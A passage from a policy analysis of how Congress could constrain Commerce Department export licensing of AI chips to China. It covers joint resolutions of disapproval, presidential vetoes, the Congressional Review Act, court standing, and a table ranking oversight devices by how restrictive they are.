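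In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove that official. GAO could still review the chip controls, but Congress probably could not let GAO's estimate of Chinese production set the export ceiling automatically.

### Joint resolutions and the veto

A joint resolution of disapproval satisfies *Chadha*, but the president can veto it. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 of these resolutions against arms sales and that none has blocked a sale. In 1986 both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override the vetoes.

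This record understates Congress's influence. Before the 1986 override vote, Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win support, and other administrations have delayed or changed sales before formally notifying Congress. This pressure works when the president wants to avoid a public fight, but an administration that openly favoured chip sales would have less reason to compromise.

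Warren has also used the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure against BIS. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS submitted the suspension to Congress, which it had not done with its order on the Diffusion Rule. Warren and ten other senators introduced *S. J. Res. 112* (2026) to reject the suspension, and the resolution reached the Senate calendar.

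A simple majority can pass such a resolution in the Senate, so from January Democrats could send some to Trump without any Republican votes, but he could veto them. The procedure also excludes decisions about a single named company, so Congress could use it against a general change in licensing policy but not against a licence to sell chips to Tencent.

Congress has more leverage when it writes limits into a bill that the president wants. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. A resolution against one chip sale contains nothing he wants, so he would lose much less by vetoing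 it.

### Who can go to court

Suppose BIS simply failed to send Congress a report. Probably nobody could make a court order it to do so.

Individual members of Congress would have trouble suing because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that they usually cannot bring a case over an injury to Congress as a whole. A committee or chamber would have a better claim if it voted to sue, but the president's allies might control it, and the case could still be undecided when that Congress ends.

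A committee's chair or senior minority member might do better to request licensing records personally, because ECRA gives that right to the holder of the office. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks says the right covers licence conditions and the evidence behind a decision. In 2020 a federal appeals court let members of a House committee sue under a different law that gave them a right to information. The members later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling, so Warren or Meeks could cite its reasoning but not rely on it as precedent.

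Companies and campaign groups face another obstacle in *NRDC v. Hodel* (1988), where the same appeals court held that Congress, not the courts, should judge whether an agency's report to Congress was good enough. A group might have a stronger claim if the law required publication, as Stanton's effectiveness bill would, because the public would have been denied information it was legally entitled to. The group would still need a law that lets it sue. The Administrative Procedure Act normally provides one, but ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from it.

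Lawsuits over licences are also difficult, especially for people who think BIS is too lenient. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can point to the lost sale, even if ECRA leaves it few grounds to sue. When BIS approves a sale that Congress banned, the harm is to national security, which no private person has a clear right to defend in court. A competing AI developer might claim that the sale strengthened its Chinese rival, but it would struggle to show that it lost customers because of those particular chips.

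Congress can itself punish a missed report by cutting an agency's budget, blocking nominees or issuing subpoenas. It can also forbid licences until the report arrives. If BIS issued a licence anyway, it might be invalid, and the exporter could face prosecution under the next president. Exporters such as Nvidia would therefore have a strong reason to check that Congress had received the report.

### How much discretion each device removes

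The table ranks the devices from least to most restrictive.

| Device | What officials can still do | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing report with no consequence | Approve any sale | Wasted staff time, or false reassurance |
| Effectiveness review | Approve any sale, even against a published finding | A wrong verdict misleads Congress until someone corrects it |
| Notice and a 30-day wait, with or without a joint resolution | Approve any sale that Congress does not block by law | A harmless sale is a month late, or a harmful one goes ahead |
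| Certification | Approve what a named official will certify | Strict wording blocks harmless sales, or an official certifies something false |
| Assessment that sets a limit | Approve sales below the limit | A wrong estimate lets in chips that are too powerful, or closes the market for a year |
| Temporary ban | Refuse licences until the ban ends | Lost sales and more business for Huawei until then |
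| Permanent ban | Refuse licences | The same losses until Congress changes the law |

Certification could belong almost anywhere in the lower half of the table, depending on its wording. The AI OVERWATCH Act's test on relative computing power is close to a ban if read strictly, while the certifications in the July version are barely stricter than a notice requirement.

The harm from a mistake also depends on who makes it. If BIS wrongly approved the sale of 100,000 H200s, China's usable compute would rise by roughly 3.6%, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and the chips would keep working for years after BIS reversed its decision. If Congress wrongly banned the same sale, Nvidia would lose revenue and some buyers would turn to Huawei. The immediate loss would be small because Nvidia already expects no revenue from China, but the long-term loss could be larger if those buyers rewrote their software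 for Huawei's chips and stayed with them. A sunset clause would end a mistaken ban sooner, but those buyers might not return.
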